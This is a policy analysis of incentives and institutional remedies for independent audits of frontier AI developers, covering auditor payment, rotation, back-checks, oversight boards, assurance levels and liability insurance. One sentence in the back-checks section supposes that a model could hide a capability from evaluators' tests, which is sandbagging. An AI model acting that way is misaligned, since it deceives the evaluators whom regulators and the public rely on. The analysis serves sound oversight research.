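The effect of these differences on an auditor's incentives depends on three quantities. F is the future profit an auditor would lose by displeasing its client, p is the chance that a lenient report comes to light, and L is what the auditor would then lose. An auditor gains from leniency if F is greater than p × L. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose an auditor works for six developers. Each pays $2 million a year, half of it profit, and would normally stay for four more years. A harsh report to one developer could cost the auditor $4 million in future profit (F). If exposure would drive away all six clients, the loss (L) is $24 million, and leniency is more profitable on average whenever the probability of exposure, p, is below one in six.

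The size of the fee cancels out, so an auditor with n equal clients gains from leniency whenever p is below 1/n. A notified body with 500 equal clients would gain only if p were below 0.2%. This is the clearest reason to expect developer payment to do more harm in AI than in devices. The problem gets worse if the other clients stay after the auditor is exposed. A developer that wants an easy audit might do so unless a regulator revoked the auditor's licence or customers stopped trusting its reports.

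The next table assumes that p is 5% without extra checks, that a repeat audit exposes leniency 80% of the time, and that an auditor can replace clients it has to give up.

| Arrangement | F | p × L | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $4 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| A common fund pays, but the developer still chooses | $4 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| The auditor must leave after three years | $2 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
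| An independent team repeats one audit in five | $4 million | $4.8 million | No |
| Three-year limit, and a team repeats one audit in ten | $2 million | $3.0 million | No |
| A regulator assigns the auditor every year | About zero | $1.2 million | No |

For evaluators that charge nothing and mainly fear losing access, having a regulator assign them would reduce F only if the law also guaranteed access to whichever evaluator the regulator chose.

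### Taking the choice away from the developer

When a public body appoints the auditor, the auditor no longer risks losing its next contract by writing a harsh report. Stein and colleagues describe auditors as getting selected again by being lenient if the company chooses them, and by doing good work if a public body does. The best evidence that this matters comes from Gujarat's pollution audits and Italy's town halls.

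Italy could draw lots among more than 150,000 accountants, but a lottery among half a dozen AI evaluators might assign a biosecurity group to test whether a model deceives its users. A regulator would have to limit each draw to organisations qualified for the task, which might leave only one or two. A lottery that small hardly differs from direct appointment, so the regulator might as well choose the evaluator itself.

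Developers would also object to giving an outsider they don't trust access to their secrets. The regulator could let each developer reject one candidate, but developers would tend to reject the strictest. In the earlier example of three assessors, random assignment leads to a false pass 33% of the time. Rejecting the strictest assessor raises this to 40%, which is still below the 50% that the developer gets by choosing the most lenient.

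*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. It estimates the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Six companies would then provide $60 million to $300 million a year, and even the lower figure would pay for 30 of the $2 million audits in the example.

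Gujarat's trial used a central fund too, but it also took away the factories' choice of auditor. A fund that pays whichever auditor the developer picks would not change F. Koivula and Tlaie avoid this by letting the fund choose the auditor, but it still matters who controls the fund. They want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money, and an independent non-profit to run the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its assessment could stop paying, which would put the fund under the pressure that auditors face now, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

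*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers in high-stakes industries. It recommends none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

Rotating auditors every few years leaves them less future business to protect and less time to become friendly with the company's staff. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which reviews research on audits in many industries, cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

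The evidence that compulsory rotation solves this is mixed. One study of financial audits found relatively few benefits from changing the lead partner, but companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that the new partner noticed old mistakes. Rotation also loses the knowledge that the previous auditor built up. Wijk and colleagues had to return to OpenAI twice before they had a reliable set of records, and a newly rotated auditor would face similar difficulties. There are also so few qualified organisations that a developer would soon return to its first auditor. Rotating the lead auditor within an organisation loses less knowledge, but the organisation still wants to keep the client.

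The EU lets a device maker apply to only one notified body at a time and makes it disclose earlier refusals. AI evaluators usually write reports instead of granting or refusing approval, so the rule would need adapting. A regulator could require developers to tell it and their next auditor about every assessor they had engaged, every engagement that ended early and every trial audit. The next auditor would then know where to look hardest. This would change current practice, because developers sometimes don't name the outside evaluators they used.

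Such a list would be easy to keep, but it wouldn't stop a developer from going to the most lenient assessor first. In the earlier shopping example, disclosure reduced false passes only from 72% to about 60%. A developer could also discuss the scope with several auditors and sign with the one that asked for least. Some engagements end for innocent reasons, such as price or security, so it would be fairer to give the list to the regulator than to publish it.

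### Checking the auditors

Back-checks, which repeat a sample of audits, raise p, so they can work even while developers choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat provides some evidence for this, and financial auditing provides more. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the American audit regulator could inspect did better work than those it could not, who were typically auditors of foreign companies.

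If audits cost $2 million each, repeating one in five in full would add an average of $400,000 per audit. Repeating only selected parts would cost less. A second team can rerun a test exactly only if the developer has kept the same version of the model, with the same filters and tools, so a law would have to require developers to keep them. Repeating a judgement, such as whether a safety plan is adequate, would give only a second opinion.

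Once a model is public, evaluators can also test it through ordinary accounts without the developer knowing, much as Stiftung Warentest buys products from shops. Raji and colleagues report that unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, while announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems. Secret testers may have to break the developer's terms of service, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "safe harbors", which would protect researchers who follow agreed rules from lawsuits and account bans.

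A back-check won't reveal a mistake that both teams make. If the model hides an ability from the first team's test, it will probably hide it from the same test a month later. Some repeat teams should therefore design their own tests, even though this makes differences between the results harder to interpret.

**Published scope and terms.** According to Raji and colleagues, the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit of its product, controlled the scope and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. If developers had to publish an audit's scope, the access they gave and any limits on publication, readers could at least see what the auditor had not examined. For example, readers know that the METR and Redwood Research inquiry at OpenAI did not assess the company's safeguards because METR and Redwood published the excluded topics.

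Publication costs little, but it can't fix a scope that the law makes too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour in any meaningful way, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Publication also does little if readers have no power over the developer. Regulators and large business customers could act on what they read, but most people at risk could not.

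**An oversight board.** Someone has to order the back-checks and punish bad auditors. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues recommend a similar board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution. It would set the standards and expected scope of audits, and could require rotation, discipline auditors and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

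*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit version that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and pay more than government salaries. Much of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing. The paper admits that conflicts of interest have remained a problem in financial auditing since the post-Enron reforms.

Weil doubts that any such body could keep private verifiers honest. It would need enough expertise to overrule them and enough independence to resist powerful companies, and a government with such a body would have much less reason to use private verifiers. This is too pessimistic, because rereading a sample of audits takes far fewer experts than doing all of them. The EU supervises notified bodies this way without assessing most devices itself, though its supervision has been uneven. An AI board would also have to write many of its own standards, whereas financial auditors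 already had detailed professional standards that the American board could use.

### How deep does an audit go?

A published scope shows what an auditor examined, but not how much confidence to place in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate that confidence. It recommends that all frontier AI meet at least AAL-1 and that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. When the paper appeared in January 2026, AAL-3 was not yet practical and AAL-4 was not feasible.

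| Level | Length | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Requests to several versions of a model; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals; internal safety documents; staff interviews | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
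| AAL-3 | Several years | All model internals; authority to examine anything relevant | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value, as TÜV Rheinland's auditors took PIP's paperwork. Reliably detecting a fraud like PIP's would probably require AAL-3, although a good auditor at AAL-2 might notice that the purchasing records made no sense.

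The paper's independence rules get stricter at higher levels. At every level, pay must not depend on the results. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should separate auditing from consulting and avoid getting a large part of their income from one client. The paper also recommends waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, public registers of conflicts of interest, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. Because experts are scarce, a recent employee of a developer could still do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor.

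These rules limit the damage from developer payment but don't end the practice. Only AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the company, so developers could go on paying for assessments at the two levels that were closest to practical use. The paper calls for urgent research on other ways to fund assessments, with progress by the end of 2026. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well but have an interest in how the market develops.

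Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing six developers would cost $30 million, half of Koivula and Tlaie's lowest estimate of what their fund would raise. Finding enough people who can do the audits will be harder.

### Separating advice from assessment

Raji and colleagues cite several studies of auditors who also sell advice or other services. Financial auditors did lower-quality work when clients were willing to buy other services from them later. Car-testing stations with more to sell passed more cars that broke emissions limits, and pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they had other business with the company. But in one study, the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of independent reports to takeover targets.

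A rule banning auditors from consulting for the companies they assess would be simple to write, but it would be harder to decide what counts as consulting in AI. The people who design a test often need to help run it and interpret the results. Thurnherr and colleagues say the boundary between these stages is sometimes blurry and that a test may need to be adapted to a particular model. Completely separating consulting from auditing could therefore leave the final judgement to people who don't understand the test.

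Reporting a weakness so that the developer can fix it should stay legal. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's computer systems and then work with the client to close the gaps. The danger is in letting an auditor certify a safeguard it was paid to design. For tests, the European Ombudsman's compromise for medicines would transfer well. Under it, at least one of the people leading the assessment should have had no prominent part in the advice. Because there are so few experts, that is more realistic than finding an entirely new team.

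### Competing licensed verifiers

Some reformers think competition between private assessors could be a strength. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license several private regulators and that companies buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the results the regulators must achieve, and the regulators would decide how to achieve them. Companies could switch regulators for a cheaper or more efficient service, but regulators would not compete on how well they protected the public, because their licences would set that standard.

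Letting developers choose their verifier could produce better methods than a government rulebook. Suppose one verifier needs two months to establish that a safeguard works, and another can do it equally well in a week with automated tests. A developer who chooses the faster one saves time without reducing safety, and the slower one has a reason to improve. Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments could also align their licensing rules so that a private regulator could work in several countries. They concede that regulatory markets will not suit every situation.

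Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version in which certified developers get protection from lawsuits. The non-profit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation for IVOs, the kind of assessor that California will designate. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists market advantage, legal certainty and protection from lawsuits as possible rewards for taking part.

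Weil reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which a state agency may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The design depends on the government being able to measure results. It can count car crashes and compare two verifiers' records after a few years, but it can't do that for an AI-assisted biological attack that has never happened. If officials can't tell a cheap, good verifier from a cheap, bad one, competition on cost can easily become competition on leniency, as it did among Gujarat's auditors. Fathom includes a possible "race to the bottom" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. According to Weil, supporters usually answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier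 that is too lenient, but officials would first have to detect the leniency.

Ball recognises that many of the experts a verifier needs will come from AI companies and may own shares in them. Possible rules include requiring staff to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the verifier's board, and capping the proportion of staff from industry. These rules deal with individuals' interests but not with the verifier's own need for clients. There is also a risk that experts will move back into industry. Ball now works at OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on which he was an adviser.

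Competing verifiers could work for risks that officials can measure, such as how often a safeguard fails against a set of secret attacks. For rare catastrophes, there is little reason to expect competition to reward accuracy.

### Making insurers do the checking

Weil would keep private assessors but make them pay for their mistakes. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would assess them before setting a price. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay any resulting claims, so it would have a reason to be accurate even if nobody exposed a bad report. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO and require safety improvements as a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which requires less knowledge of AI than supervising auditors does.

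Inspection and insurance have long been linked. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first TÜV. Fire insurers backed the American testing laboratory UL from 1894 because they lost money when buildings burned. By contrast, TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP but did not insure it.

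These examples involved frequent accidents that an insurer could afford to cover. Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer has $10 billion of cover, the expected damage is $1 billion a year but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. The premium would therefore reflect about 1% of the expected damage.

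Weil proposes using insurance for harms that insurers can afford to cover, and other measures for the rest. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Developers could share the cost of a disaster that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, and courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Weil also argues that precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better protection against model theft, would make disasters less likely. That is plausible for security failures, but less so for a model's ability to help design a weapon, which may cause no insured losses until someone uses it.

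Insurers also often lack the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers of businesses that use AI can't see which models their clients run or whether promised safeguards exist. It also reports that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security. Compulsory insurance for a few frontier developers would give insurers more power to demand access, but they would still depend on the same immature tests as everyone else.

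Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, disagrees with Weil about competition. Weil expects competing insurers to price risks accurately, because those that charge too little lose money on claims. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers. A company insuring against a one-in-1,000 event could undercharge for decades before finding out.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, therefore prefers one specialised insurer that covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its customers. A developer couldn't insure itself through a company it owned and controlled. Each member of the mutual would have a reason to watch its rivals, since it would help pay for their accidents. But the members could agree to overlook a risky practice that they all found profitable, so a public regulator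 would still need to check the insurer's assessments.

### Assessment by a public body

A government institute has no clients to lose, can use classified information and can keep its tests secret. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies did more of the auditing in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where failures could badly hurt outsiders, checks were costly and the information was sensitive. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for the most serious risks, especially when the tests require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could run standard tests and check companies' procedures and security.

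The study describes how nine regimes divide the work but does not identify which regimes work best. These divisions may reflect history and politics as well as good design.

Staffing is the main cost. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff numbers of other American regulators to the size of the country's AI industry in 2024. This gave 100–200 people based on the medical device regulator, 600–900 based on aviation and 1,250–2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. These estimates are rough, and the industry has grown enormously since. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, while its American counterpart has substantially less.

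*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for mostly private audits because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and because concentrating so much power over AI in one institution would be dangerous. Public assessors can also bend to pressure, as the FDA did over ReGen's knee implant. A government that can force a model off the market may be tempted to use its assessments to reward or punish particular companies. Publishing the criteria and letting an outside team repeat some of the tests would reduce that risk, though not for tests that rely on classified information.

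If public institutes ran the most dangerous tests, private auditors would also be left with the work that requires the least secret information, which is the easiest to assign at random and re-check. Stein and colleagues suggest that the public body keep a pool of accredited private experts to appoint when demand rises. The public body could also use that pool to appoint the auditors of developers' safety plans, so that developers would no longer choose them.
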